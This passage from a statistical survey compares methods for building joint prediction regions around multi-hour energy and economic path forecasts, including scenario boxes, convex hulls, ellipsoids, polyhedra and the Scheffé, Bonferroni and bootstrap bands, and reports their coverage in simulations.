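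$$\left(\frac{497}{501}\right)^{24} \approx 82.5\%.$$

More than one in six new days therefore fall outside a box that contains 91% of the scenarios used to build it, even though those scenarios come from exactly the right distribution.

| Method | Own scenarios inside, $S = 500$ | New days inside, $S = 500$ | New days inside, $S = 5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted intervals | 91% | 82.5% | 90% |
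| Chebyshev band | 90% | about 81% | 89% |
| Max-statistic box | 90% | about 89% | 90% |

*Coverage for 24 independent normal errors and a 90% target.*

The max-statistic box loses much less coverage because the forecaster takes only one extreme number, the multiplier, from the scenarios. The other two methods take 48 limits from the tails of the sample, and each limit is a little too tight. Correlation between the hours reduces the loss, and perfect correlation eliminates it.

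If the scenarios come from a copula or a simulation model, the simplest way to reduce the loss of coverage is to draw more of them. *Time-Simultaneous Prediction Bands* (Chan, 2011) used 5,000 paths for the mortality forecasts, and that many would reduce the loss in the 24-hour case to one percentage point or less. Golestaneh and Gooi used 500 scenarios for 11 daylight hours. If those hours were independent, a 95% box from adjusted intervals would contain about 92% of new days. Real solar power is correlated across hours, so the share would be somewhat higher.

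A forecaster who works with real past paths cannot draw more of them, and has to adjust the share of paths that the box encloses instead. Kolsrud's 2015 method uses the bootstrap to choose how many of the most central paths to enclose, so that the box's expected coverage equals the nominal level.

A newer method for wind and solar power includes a similar correction. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski (2026), in *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions of Renewable Generation*, forecast the rest of a day from its first hours by collecting similar past days. They rank the curves by depth, a measure of how often a curve lies between pairs of the others, and enclose the deepest ones. The envelope of the deepest 90% does not have 90% coverage, because depth measures how central a curve is, not how probable it is. They therefore adjust the number of enclosed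 curves for each nominal level until the coverage matches that level.

### The narrowest band is hard to find

None of these methods searches for the smallest possible box. Finding the narrowest band that contains 90% of 500 scenarios means choosing which 50 to leave out, and there are about $10^{69}$ ways to choose them. Korpela, Puolamäki and Gionis (2014), in *Confidence bands for time series data*, call this the minimum-width envelope problem, which is to remove $K$ of $N$ series so that the envelope of the rest has the smallest total width.

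Korpela and colleagues prove that finding the narrowest envelope that contains $k$ of the series is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that always solved it quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, choosing $k$ sets from a collection so that they have as many elements in common as possible. It turns each set into a series of zeros and ones, with a one for every element the set lacks. The envelope is narrow wherever the chosen sets agree, so the narrowest envelope identifies the sets with the most in common.

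Korpela and colleagues' practical algorithm is greedy. At each step it removes the series whose removal narrows the envelope most. This can leave the envelope much wider than necessary, as they show with an example in which two of the values 0, 2, 4, 99 and 100 at a single hour must be removed. Removing 0 narrows the span by 2 and removing 100 narrows it by only 1, so the algorithm removes 0 and then, for the same reason, 2. The remaining three values span 96, whereas removing 99 and 100 would have left a span of 4. On their test data, the greedy bands were nevertheless the narrowest of the bands made by removing the same number of series.

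A narrow band is useful only if it also holds new series, and searching for the narrowest band makes more of them fall outside. Korpela and colleagues measured this by cross-validation, dividing the series into four parts, building the band on three, and counting how many series in the fourth fell outside. They then chose the largest number of series they could leave out when building the band while keeping at most 10% of the held-out series outside it.

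- For the hourly electricity use of one household, with 1,417 series of 24 values, they could remove 52 series. Simple counting would have allowed 141.
- For 1,507 normal heartbeats, each measured at 253 points, they could remove 26 instead of 150.
- For 520 abnormal heartbeats, also of 253 points, the envelope of all the training series still missed 10.4% of the held-out ones, so no 90% band was possible.

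The household data have the same dimension as a day-ahead forecast. They suggest that a forecaster with about four years of daily paths would need a region enclosing more than 96% of those paths for it to contain 90% of new days.

Once Korpela and colleagues had corrected every method in this way, the greedy search lost its advantage on their synthetic 25-point heartbeats. Bands that cut equal shares from each time point were slightly narrower because they could remove more series. These bands closely resemble adjusted intervals with the level set on held-out data, so the simple method loses little by not searching. The results also support Kolsrud's choice of distance, because envelopes of the series closest to the mean in ordinary Euclidean distance came to contain nearly all new series as the sample grew, far more than the intended 90%.

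### Errors in the scenarios pass into the box

Using more scenarios or a bootstrap corrects for a limited sample but doesn't show whether the scenarios resemble the real weather. Adjusted intervals rely on the assumption that a box containing a given share of the scenarios will contain a similar share of the measured paths, as Golestaneh and colleagues state in their paper on polyhedra. If the copula has too much correlation between hours, too many scenarios stay inside a narrow band, so the forecaster stops widening too early and the box misses more days than it should. Too little correlation makes the box wider than necessary. Marginal forecasts with too little spread affect the box more directly, since every limit is a scenario value.

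Chaouch's work on French electricity demand shows how large the effect can be. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each half-hour of the next day, and the max-statistic box comes from 1,000 scenarios around that mean. Chaouch generated the scenarios either by resampling the standardised error curves of past days or by drawing curves from a formula that combines a random walk with fixed ends and a normal term. Both methods used the same mean and standard deviation. At a nominal 95%, the observed coverage was 96.8% with the resampled curves and 70.9% with the formula.

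With the resampled curves, the box contained the whole day's values on 90.1% of 332 test days in 2009, compared with 70.8% for the best of four methods that do not model the changing variance, though the box was also wider. Its whole-day coverage was probably still below the nominal level. At the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, the box contained individual half-hourly values about as often as the nominal level. A box that contained whole days at the nominal rate would have contained individual values more often, since joint coverage is normally well below marginal coverage.

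The choice between two copulas fitted to the same data matters less. Golestaneh and Gooi compared the Gaussian copula with an R-vine, a more flexible copula built from many two-variable ones, for 11 hours of solar power. The R-vine fitted the data much better, with a log-likelihood of 617 against 397, but its 95% boxes were only 12% smaller in volume, or about 1% narrower per hour. Its calibration was slightly worse, with an average gap between nominal and empirical coverage of 7.6 percentage points against 6.3, but with eight months of test days that difference could easily be chance. The gaps themselves are too large to be chance, so both copulas, or the marginal forecasts they share, must have had errors that counting scenarios could not detect.

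Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a band built from the sampled paths of a large pretrained time-series model reflects the uncertainty within that model, and that only a check against held-out data can establish the band's real-world coverage.

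## Regions built directly from scenarios or from past forecast errors

The methods in the previous section all produce boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so the regions include corners where almost no day's values fall. A forecaster can cut off these corners by drawing a tight convex shape around the scenarios. Alternatively, the forecaster can build the region without scenarios, by centring it on the point forecast (a single predicted value for each hour) and taking its shape from the errors of past forecasts.

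### The convex hull of the scenarios

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions it has the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. For scenarios $x_1, \dots, x_S$, it consists of all their weighted averages,

$$y = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \theta_s x_s, \qquad \theta_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{S} \theta_s = 1.$$

In their paper on polyhedra, Golestaneh and colleagues built such hulls with Quickhull, an algorithm that lists the flat faces, or facets, that enclose the points. A forecaster who only wants to know whether the measured day $y$ lies inside the hull can skip the facets and use a linear-programming solver to look for weights $\theta_s$ that satisfy the three conditions above. For 24 hours and 500 scenarios, the solver looks for 500 weights that satisfy 25 equations. Any solution shows that the day is inside the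 hull, so the objective is arbitrary. If no solution exists, the day is outside.

A single stray scenario can stretch a hull a long way. The trimmed hull leaves out scenarios whose Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the set is too large. This distance is

$$\sqrt{(x_s - m)^\top C^{-1} (x_s - m)},$$

where $m$ is the mean and $C$ the covariance matrix of the scenarios, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the scenarios vary little. A scenario can therefore have a large distance without being extreme at any single hour. Golestaneh and colleagues dropped scenarios beyond the 99.9% point of the chi-squared distribution. With normal scenarios, this removes one in a thousand on average, or half a scenario out of 500, so trimming matters mainly when the scenarios have heavy tails.

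The forecaster cannot choose the coverage of either hull. Keeping only the 90% of scenarios closest to the centre would not produce a 90% region, because the share of scenarios inside a hull is a poor guide to the share of new days that will fall inside it.

### Why hulls miss new days even when the scenarios are perfect

Suppose the scenarios come from exactly the right distribution, so that the actual day is one more draw from it. The day lies outside the hull of the $S$ scenarios precisely when it is a vertex, or corner, of the hull of all $S+1$ points. All the points have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be a vertex. If $V_{S+1}$ is the number of vertices,

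$$P(\text{new day outside the hull}) = \frac{E[V_{S+1}]}{S+1}.$$

The statistician Bradley Efron found this identity in 1965, relating the expected volume of a hull to its expected number of vertices. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) describes a later extension to higher moments. In *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025) state the identity for any probability distribution. They also prove that the share of vertices in a single sample approximates the miss rate of that sample's own hull when there are many more points than dimensions. A forecaster can therefore estimate a hull's coverage without new data by checking whether each scenario falls inside the hull of the others. In one of the paper's examples, 15 of 100 random points in a rectangle were vertices, for an estimated miss rate of 15%. The hull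 covered 7.27 of the rectangle's 8 units of area, so the true rate was 9%. In 24 dimensions, however, the paper's error bound for 500 scenarios is 55 percentage points, too wide to be useful.

Under the identity, coverage depends on how many points are vertices of the hull. In two dimensions most points lie well inside the hull, but as dimensions are added, points can stick out in more directions, and soon nearly every point is a vertex. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017), in *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices*, derive an exact formula for the miss probability when the points are normal. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples*, give an integral for the number of facets. With 500 scenarios, the two formulas give the following.

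| Hours $D$ | New days outside the hull | New days outside the bounding box, at most | Expected facets of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 11 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.2% | 61 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.6% | 340 |
| 6 | 38% | 2.4% | 10,500 |
| 12 | 94% | 4.8% | 210 million |
| 24 | over 99.99% | 9.6% | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |

*Hull figures for 500 scenarios and normal errors. The bounding box, explained below, is the smallest box that contains the same scenarios, and its limit holds for any distribution.*

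The facet counts also explain why Quickhull became very slow for Golestaneh and colleagues above eight dimensions and did not finish above nine, where the expected number of facets passes a million.

The correlation between hours does not affect the hull figures. A linear change of coordinates turns correlated normal errors into independent ones and preserves weighted averages, so a point inside the hull stays inside. Even a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring hours gives the same miss rate as independence. A box, by contrast, needs less widening as the correlation rises.

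Only an exact linear relationship between the hours would help. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* with 500,000 simulated trials. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, increasing the dimension of the surrounding space did not change the number of points required. When the data lay on a bent curve, with only one underlying variable, the number still grew exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space. Wind power can behave like the bent curve. If the only uncertainty is when a front arrives, one number describes each day, but averaging a day with an early front and a day with a late one gives two half-sized steps, not one full step at an intermediate time.

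Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used random projection to reduce 50,000 images of handwritten digits to 10, 20 or 30 numbers each. The share of new images that fell inside the hull was 83% with 10 numbers, 12% with 20 and 0% with 30.

Adding scenarios raises the hull's coverage only slowly. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives a threshold of about $e^{D/2}$ for normal points. As the dimension $D$ grows, the hull contains almost none of the distribution if the number of points is noticeably below this threshold, and almost all of it if the number is noticeably above. For 24 hours the threshold is about 163,000 scenarios. However, it is sharp only in the limit, and Kabluchko and Zaporozhets' formula implies that a hull of 163,000 scenarios would still contain fewer than one in ten new days.

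### The box around the same scenarios

The smallest box that contains all the scenarios runs from the lowest to the highest scenario value at each hour. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014) writes it as a linear program that minimises the total width of the intervals while keeping every scenario inside. With two limits for each of the $D$ hours, the program has $2D$ variables.

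A bound on its miss rate takes one line. By the ranking argument of the previous section, the new day's value at any hour is the lowest or the highest of the $S+1$ values with probability $2/(S+1)$. Adding this up over the hours, as Bonferroni does, gives

$$P(\text{new day outside the box}) \le \frac{2D}{S+1},$$

which is $48/501 = 9.6\%$ for 24 hours and 500 scenarios. The bound holds for any dependence between the hours and is nearly exact under independence, where the miss rate is 9.1%. It also allows the forecaster to choose a minimum coverage through the number of scenarios. With 479 scenarios the box contains a new day with probability at least 90%, and with 959 at least 95%. These are averages over repeated draws of the scenarios, so a particular set can do somewhat better or worse.

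The box contains far more new days than the convex hull of the same scenarios because a day is outside the box only if it crosses one of 48 faces, whereas it is outside the hull if it crosses any of some $10^{16}$ facets. However, the box has a much larger volume.

A plan can still work on a day outside the hull. Suppose a planner chooses one quantity to limit, such as the day's total energy, before seeing the scenarios, then sets the limit so that every scenario respects it. A new day breaks the limit only if its total exceeds the totals of all 500 scenarios, which has a probability of 1 in 501, even though the day is almost certainly outside the hull. The hull's low coverage matters most to a planner who uses it as a joint region with a stated probability of containing the whole day.

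### Ellipsoids from the covariance of past errors

An ellipsoid needs no scenarios. In the form that Golestaneh and colleagues use in their paper on ellipsoids, it contains every day $x$ for which

$$(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) \le \Upsilon_p.$$

The centre $\mu$ is the point forecast for the 24 hours, $\Sigma$ is a forecast of the covariance matrix of its errors, and the scale $\Upsilon_p$ sets the size of the ellipsoid for coverage $p$. The theory section used the same ellipsoid with a known covariance matrix and a scale from the chi-squared distribution, but here the forecaster has to estimate both.

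Golestaneh and colleagues compared three ways to forecast the covariance matrix. Rolling estimation computes it from a fixed window of recent errors, and exponential smoothing gives the latest errors more weight. Both work well only if the covariance is constant or changes slowly. They chose exponential smoothing, with a decay constant of 0.99, for electricity prices. For wind and solar power, whose covariance changes faster, they chose the third method, DCC-GARCH, which comes from econometrics. Its GARCH part updates the variance at each hour from recent squared errors, and its DCC part (dynamic conditional correlation) updates the correlations similarly. The number of parameters governing the changing correlations does not increase with the number of hours.

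The chi-squared scale is right only if the errors are normal and the covariance forecast is accurate. In robust optimisation, planners often chose the scale by hand instead, anywhere between 0 and $D^2$, so the coverage of the resulting region was unknown. For 24 hours, the upper limit is 576, while the chi-squared value for 95% coverage is 36.4.

Golestaneh and colleagues used an optimiser to fit 19 scales to past data, for coverages from 5% to 95%. It minimised the average of their combined score for coverage and size, while requiring a larger scale for each higher coverage. The largest fitted scale for 24 hours was about 70, which makes the 95% ellipsoid about 39% wider in every direction than normal theory would. At low coverages, the fitted scales were smaller than the chi-squared values. Heavy-tailed errors produce this pattern, with many days close to the forecast and a few very far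 from it.

### The polyhedra P1 and P-infinity

The two prediction polyhedra use the same centre and covariance matrix as the ellipsoid, but have flat sides. Let $\Lambda$ be the upper triangular matrix for which $\Lambda^\top \Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$, known as the Cholesky factor, and let

$$z = \Lambda (x - \mu).$$

This turns 24 correlated errors into 24 uncorrelated ones with unit variance. The last entry, $z_{24}$, is the error at the last hour divided by its standard deviation. Each earlier entry $z_d$ is the part of the error at hour $d$ that the later hours do not predict, also in units of its standard deviation. The three regions limit the size of $z$ in different ways:

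$$\text{ellipsoid: } \sum_{d} z_d^2 \le \Upsilon_p, \qquad P^1: \sum_{d} |z_d| \le \Gamma_p, \qquad P^\infty: \max_{d} |z_d| \le \Delta_p.$$

In the $z$ coordinates, $P^\infty$ is a cube, the ellipsoid is a ball and $P^1$ is a diamond (an octahedron in three dimensions). In the original coordinates, these shapes are tilted and stretched to follow the correlation.

An example in the paper on polyhedra has forecasts of 37% and 40.5% of capacity for two successive hours. The errors have standard deviations of 13.3 and 11.2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.76. If the output turns out to be 50% and then 30%, both values are less than one standard deviation from their forecasts, so a marginal interval at each hour would probably contain them. But given an error of −10.5 points at the second hour, the expected error at the first is −9.4, and the actual error was +13. The difference of 22.4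 points is 2.60 times the standard deviation of the first hour's error once the second hour is known. This gives $z = (2.60, -0.93)$, whose size is 3.53 by the $P^1$ measure, 2.76 by the ellipsoid's (the square root of the sum of squares) and 2.60 by the $P^\infty$ measure. At the common scale of 2.21 that Golestaneh and colleagues use to illustrate the shapes, all three regions exclude this day. They include a day with 50% at both hours, whose sizes are 1.36, 0.99 and 0.84.

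If $P^1$, the ellipsoid and $P^\infty$ all use the same scale, $P^1$ lies inside the ellipsoid, which lies inside $P^\infty$. They therefore need different scales to reach the same coverage. For 24 independent standard normal errors and 90% coverage, the limit is about 23.0 on the sum of absolute errors ($\Gamma$), 5.76 on the square root of the sum of squared errors ($\sqrt{\Upsilon}$) and 2.85 on the largest absolute error ($\Delta$).

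Golestaneh and colleagues know of no simple formula for the volumes of the polyhedra. The part of a polyhedron between zero and full capacity has no simple formula, but the whole polyhedron does, because it is a linear image of a cube or a diamond:

$$V(P^\infty) = (2\Delta_p)^D \sqrt{\det \Sigma}, \qquad V(P^1) = \frac{(2\Gamma_p)^D}{D!} \sqrt{\det \Sigma}.$$

For normal errors at 90% coverage, the root volumes of $P^1$ and $P^\infty$ are 6% and 28% larger than the ellipsoid's. Changing the covariance matrix scales all three volumes by the same factor, so these percentages hold for any correlation.

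Unlike the ellipsoid, both polyhedra depend on the order of the hours. If the forecaster lists the hours backwards, each $z_d$ becomes the part of an error that the earlier hours do not predict, and the flat sides point in other directions. The method provides no basis for choosing one order over another.

Planners already used a related polyhedron, usually without stating its coverage. It limits the sum $\sum_d |x_d - c_d| / w_d$ to an "uncertainty budget" and keeps each hour's value $x_d$ within $w_d$ of its centre $c_d$. The limit on the sum is $P^1$ with a diagonal covariance matrix, so this region does not account for correlation. The planner sets the budget by judgement.

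### Setting the scale from the last 60 days

For the polyhedra, Golestaneh and colleagues replaced the search for an optimal scale with a simple count. For each of the last 60 days they computed the size of the error that had occurred, using that day's own point forecast and covariance forecast:

$$\text{score}_i = \lVert \Lambda_i (x_i - \mu_i) \rVert, \qquad i = t-60, \dots, t-1,$$

with the sum of absolute values for $P^1$ and the largest absolute value for $P^\infty$. They sorted the scores and took the one at position $60p$, rounded to a whole number, as the scale for day $t$. A 90% region uses the 54th smallest of the 60 scores and a 95% region the 57th. The next day, the oldest score drops out and a new one comes in. They chose the window of 60 days by cross-validation.

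The scores reflect any errors in the forecasts, including errors in the covariance matrix. If the forecaster overestimates the correlation, as in the theory section's example, the past scores are too large, as is the new one, so the region expands until it would have contained the outcomes on the intended share of the last 60 days. The region still has the wrong shape and is larger than necessary.

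This count gives coverage slightly below the target. If the 60 past scores and the new one are equally likely to fall in any order, the new score is no larger than the 54th smallest past score with probability $54/61 = 88.5\%$, and no larger than the 57th with probability 93.4%. Split conformal calibration, described in a later section, corrects this by using a score slightly higher in the ranking.

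A 60-day window also makes the scale noisy. The 95% scale is the fourth-largest score in the window, so one bad day can move it. Even if the days are independent and nothing changes over time, the true coverage of a 90% region varies between windows with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A longer window would reduce this noise but would react more slowly to a change of season or forecasting model.

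### What the optimiser receives

$P^1$ has one facet for each combination of signs of the $z_d$, or $2^D$ in total, while $P^\infty$ has two for each dimension, or $2D$. For 24 hours that is 16,777,216 facets against 48. Golestaneh and colleagues infer from a two-dimensional drawing that the two regions have equally many facets and so require about the same computation from an optimiser. The counts are equal in two dimensions, where both regions have four sides, but not in higher dimensions.

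A linear program can handle $P^1$ all the same, because it does not have to list the facets. It needs 24 additional variables $t_d$ and the conditions

$$-t_d \le z_d \le t_d \quad \text{for all } d, \qquad \sum_{d} t_d \le \Gamma_p,$$

which are 49 inequalities in total. They allow exactly the same days as the 16.8 million facets.

A robust plan has to respect its limits at the worst point of the region. Suppose the load on a power line is a weighted sum $a^\top x$ of the hourly outputs, and let $b = (\Lambda^{-1})^\top a$. The largest load over each region is then

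$$a^\top \mu + \Gamma_p \max_d |b_d| \;\; (P^1), \qquad a^\top \mu + \Delta_p \sum_d |b_d| \;\; (P^\infty), \qquad a^\top \mu + \sqrt{\Upsilon_p \textstyle\sum_d b_d^2} \;\; (\text{ellipsoid}).$$

The maximum and the sum of absolute values can both be written as linear inequalities, so a linear planning problem stays linear with either polyhedron. The ellipsoid adds the square root of a sum of squares, which makes the problem a second-order cone program. Such programs are convex and solvable, but Golestaneh and colleagues consider their nonlinearity a practical drawback.

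A planner with linear limits can use a convex hull without computing it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the scenarios, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the largest load over the hull always occurs at one of the scenarios. The planner therefore only needs to check each of the 500 scenarios.

| Region | What the forecaster needs | Can the forecaster choose the coverage? | Description for 24 hours |
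|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull, trimmed or not | Scenarios | No | Up to 500 points |
| Bounding box | Scenarios | Only a minimum, through the number of scenarios | 48 limits |
| Ellipsoid | Point forecast, covariance forecast, past errors | Yes | One quadratic inequality |
| $P^1$ | Same as the ellipsoid | Yes | 49 linear inequalities with 24 extra variables |
| $P^\infty$ | Same as the ellipsoid | Yes | 48 linear inequalities |

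Scenarios follow the spread, skew and limits of tomorrow's marginal forecasts. The covariance forecast instead reacts to recent errors, so an ellipsoid or polyhedron does not widen before the first uncertain day after a calm spell. Like the max-statistic box, these regions are symmetric, so they can extend past zero or full capacity. They also fail for hours whose error is always zero, so Golestaneh and colleagues used only the hours from 7:00 to 17:00 for solar power in their paper on ellipsoids.

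The best shape for an optimiser also depends on the problem. If a plan has quadratic constraints, a single ellipsoid is more practical than a polyhedron. The ellipsoid leads to a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle, while the polyhedron makes the problem NP-hard.

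## Simulation studies and economic forecasts

A forecaster can check the coverage of a joint region on real data only roughly, because a record rarely holds more than a few hundred independent cases. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the process that generates the data and can draw as many futures from it as needed. Economists have done most of these simulation studies, for forecasts of inflation or growth over the next several quarters. Central banks publish such forecasts as fan charts. Wolf and Wunderli (2012), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, point out that the Bank of England and Norway's central bank make their charts by joining marginal intervals.

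### Four ways to draw a band around a path

All four methods in these studies produce a joint box, with one interval per period around a point forecast. The oldest is that of Jordà and Marcellino (2010), in *Path forecast evaluation*. They start from the ellipsoid for normal errors, which the statistician Henry Scheffé had used in 1953 for testing many hypotheses at once, and approximate it by a box. Let $P$ be the lower triangular matrix for which $PP^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. Its entry $P_{hj}$ measures how strongly the new shock in period $j$ affects the error in period $h$. The half-width of the Scheffé band in period $h$ is

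$$w_h = \sum_{j=1}^{h} |P_{hj}| \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2_{j,p}}{j}}.$$

The absolute values are a later correction by Anna Staszewska-Bystrova. Without them, coverage can fall close to zero when $P$ has negative entries.

Jordà and Marcellino take the covariance matrix from the forecasting model. *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts* (Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino, 2012) keeps their formula but estimates the matrix from past path errors. The forecaster collects earlier forecasts of the whole path, subtracts the actual outcomes, and computes the covariance of the error vectors. This works even for forecasts from a commercial firm or central bank that does not disclose its model.

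Staszewska-Bystrova (2009), in *Bootstrap Confidence Bands for Forecast Paths*, uses a bootstrap instead of a formula. It resamples the fitted model's errors to create artificial histories that end in the same values as the real one, refits the model to each, and simulates a path forward. To make a 90% band from 1,000 paths, the forecaster removes 100 of them, one at a time. Each step considers the paths with the highest or lowest value in some period, at most $2D$ of them, and removes the one farthest from the point forecast. The band is the envelope of the remaining 900 paths. Each removed path had the highest or lowest remaining value in some period, so it lies outside the final band, which therefore contains exactly 90% of the paths.

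Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, bootstrap the largest standardised error:

1. Generate an artificial history and its continuation.
2. Refit the model to the artificial history alone, and compute its forecasts and their standard errors.
3. Subtract the forecasts from the continuation, divide each error by its standard error, and record the largest absolute value.
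4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the $p$-quantile of the recorded values as the multiplier for every period.

This method is the max-statistic box with bootstrap errors as its scenarios. Refitting the model in step 2 lets the errors include uncertainty about the model's parameters. Wolf and Wunderli prove that the coverage approaches the nominal level as the history grows, provided that the distribution of the bootstrap errors converges to that of the real ones.

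### The dispute over the Scheffé band

Wolf and Wunderli consider the division in the Scheffé formula a mistake. For two independent errors with unit variance, the 95% ellipsoid is a circle with a radius of 2.45. The smallest square that contains this circle has a half-width of 2.45, while a square built directly for 95% joint coverage needs a half-width of only 2.24. The first version of the Scheffé formula, which divides $\chi^2_{D,p}$ by $D$ in every period, gives a half-width of 1.73, that of the largest square that fits inside the circle. That square contains 84% of outcomes, fewer than the 90% that two ordinary marginal 95% intervals jointly contain.

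Jordà and colleagues chose the inner square because they want a band that spreads the uncertainty evenly over the path. They find the outer square too conservative for most forecasts because it protects against a case in which all the error falls in a single period.

The final formula, with $\chi^2_{j,p}/j$, has a similar problem. Its first interval is always the marginal interval, so with normal errors the joint coverage cannot exceed the nominal level. If the errors are independent, the later intervals are narrower than the marginal ones. For 12 periods and $p = 0.9$, the half-width falls from 1.64 standard deviations in the first period to 1.24 in the last, and the band contains the whole path only about 10% of the time, compared with 28% for marginal intervals.

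The opposite happens with a random walk, in which each period adds a new shock to all the earlier ones. The terms in the formula add up period by period, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. The half-width therefore rises from 1.64 standard deviations in the first period to 4.7 in the twelfth, where Bonferroni would use 2.64. Wolf and Wunderli warn against unbalanced regions, giving the extreme example of a marginal 90% interval for the first period and no limits afterwards, which has 90% joint coverage but is useless. The Scheffé band gets closer to this extreme when the errors accumulate.

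Jordà and colleagues also judge coverage differently. They count a path as covered if its Mahalanobis distance from the forecast is below a threshold they derive from the band, even if the path leaves the band in some period. They want to detect "stray trajectories as opposed to stray observations". Their simulations use an AR(1) process, in which each value is a fixed multiple $\rho$ of the previous one plus a new shock. The table gives their results for 12 periods and a nominal level of 68%, with normal shocks and known parameters.

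| Band | Whole path inside, $\rho = 0.5$ | Whole path inside, $\rho = 0.9$ | Distance criterion, $\rho = 0.5$ | Distance criterion, $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Bonferroni | 75% | 85% | 97% | 35% |
| Scheffé | 33% | 60% | 68% | 68% |

Jordà and Marcellino reported approximately correct coverage for their Scheffé band. This is true under the distance criterion, but under the definition of joint coverage used here it is true only when the errors are persistent and the nominal level is high. At a nominal level of 95%, the band contained the whole path 94% of the time for $\rho = 0.9$ and 81% of the time for $\rho = 0.5$. Someone reading the limits off a chart cannot apply the distance criterion, because it depends on the correlations between the errors.

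### Coverage and width with a known process

Staszewska-Bystrova tested the envelope on a model with realistic dynamics, largely following Jordà and Marcellino's design. The model was a vector autoregression, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. It covered US inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate, with coefficients estimated from quarterly data for 1960 to 2004. Each experiment used 1,000 simulated histories, with 2,000 bootstrap paths for each. The coverage ranges below span the three variables, for 12-quarter forecasts and a nominal level of 95%.

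| Band | Coverage, 60 quarters of data | Coverage, 100 quarters of data | Average width for inflation, 100 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (bootstrap) | 77–78% | 80–81% | 8.2 points |
| Bonferroni | 86–92% | 93% | 9.8 points |
| Scheffé | 81–90% | 88–91% | 12.0 points |
| Envelope of closest paths | 92–94% | 94–95% | 10.8 points |

With 60 quarters of data, only the envelope's coverage came close to the nominal 95%. The Bonferroni and Scheffé bands use large-sample formulas, which understate parameter uncertainty in short samples. The Scheffé band was the widest on average but had lower coverage than the Bonferroni band. At a nominal 68% with 100 quarters of data, coverage was 69% to 74% for the envelope and 76% to 79% for the Bonferroni band. The envelope was also 4% to 11% narrower, as expected, because Bonferroni bands are too wide at low coverage levels.

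Wolf and Wunderli ran a larger comparison, simulating 1,000 histories per process and 100 continuations of each history. They fitted autoregressive models, choosing the order by a standard statistical criterion. Nominal coverage was 90%. The table shows joint coverage and, after the slash, root volume for forecasts of 24 periods from histories of 400 observations.

| Band | Persistent AR(2) | Alternating AR(2) | Moving average | Threshold model |
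|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 47% / 15.7 | 15% / 4.1 | 10% / 3.7 | 21% / 1.6 |
| Scheffé | 89% / 35.3 | 49% / 5.3 | 29% / 4.4 | 80% / 2.7 |
| Envelope of closest paths | 90% / 25.1 | 86% / 6.9 | 83% / 6.2 | 84% / 2.7 |
| Largest standardised error | 90% / 24.1 | 90% / 7.0 | 89% / 6.3 | 89% / 3.0 |

*Results from Wolf and Wunderli. The AR(2) coefficients are 1.75 and −0.85 (persistent) and −0.7 and −0.2 (alternating). The moving-average coefficient is 0.5. The threshold model, which others had fitted to US unemployment, switches between two sets of coefficients.*

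The bootstrap of the largest error keeps coverage within about one percentage point of 90%, even though the fitted model has the wrong form for the last two processes. The Scheffé band fails in both ways its formula implies. For the persistent process, it covers 89% of paths but has a root volume 46% larger than that of the bootstrap box. For the two processes with weakly dependent errors, it contains fewer than half of the paths.

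The envelope's coverage falls short mostly because too few paths were sampled, which more computing time would fix. Like the Chebyshev band, the envelope takes its limits from single sampled paths, so it can lose up to about $2D/(S+1)$ of its coverage, where $D$ is the number of periods and $S$ the number of paths. Wolf and Wunderli used 1,000 bootstrap paths, which implies coverage of about 89% for 6 periods, 88% for 12 and 85% for 24. With 400 observations, the envelope achieved 89%, 87–88% and 86% for the three less persistent AR(2) processes. Drawing 10,000 paths would reduce the loss at 24 periods to half a point. The bootstrap of the largest error, like any max-statistic box, loses very little coverage in this way. For the moving-average processes, the envelope's coverage was another 2 to 4 points below the level implied by the number of paths, which is a real disadvantage of the method.

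Wolf and Wunderli found no noticeable difference in width between the two bootstrap bands after adjusting for coverage, except that the envelope did worse when the process was persistent and the history was short. With 100 observations of the persistent AR(2) process, the envelope had 95% coverage and was 36% wider than the other band.

Wolf and Wunderli also raise theoretical objections to the envelope. Nobody had proved that its coverage approaches the nominal level. The envelope method generates histories by running the model backwards from the last observations, and the backward model's shocks are independent only if the original shocks are normal. If the errors are skewed, the method may also place the band on the wrong side of the forecast. Staszewska-Bystrova had tested only normal shocks. Wolf and Wunderli found that with heavy-tailed or skewed shocks, all the methods lost some coverage,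 but theirs lost less than the envelope.

### Normal limits, short records and wrong models

The Scheffé and Bonferroni bands take their limits from the normal distribution, so their coverage can fall when the errors aren't normal, even if everything else is right. Jordà and colleagues replaced the normal shocks in the AR(1) process with heavy-tailed ones of the same variance, from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. With known parameters, $\rho = 0.5$ and 12 periods, coverage fell from 95% to 87% for the 95% Bonferroni band and from 81% to 75% for the Scheffé band. The Bonferroni band uses 99.58% marginal intervals, whose limits lie far out in the tails, where the two distributions differ most.

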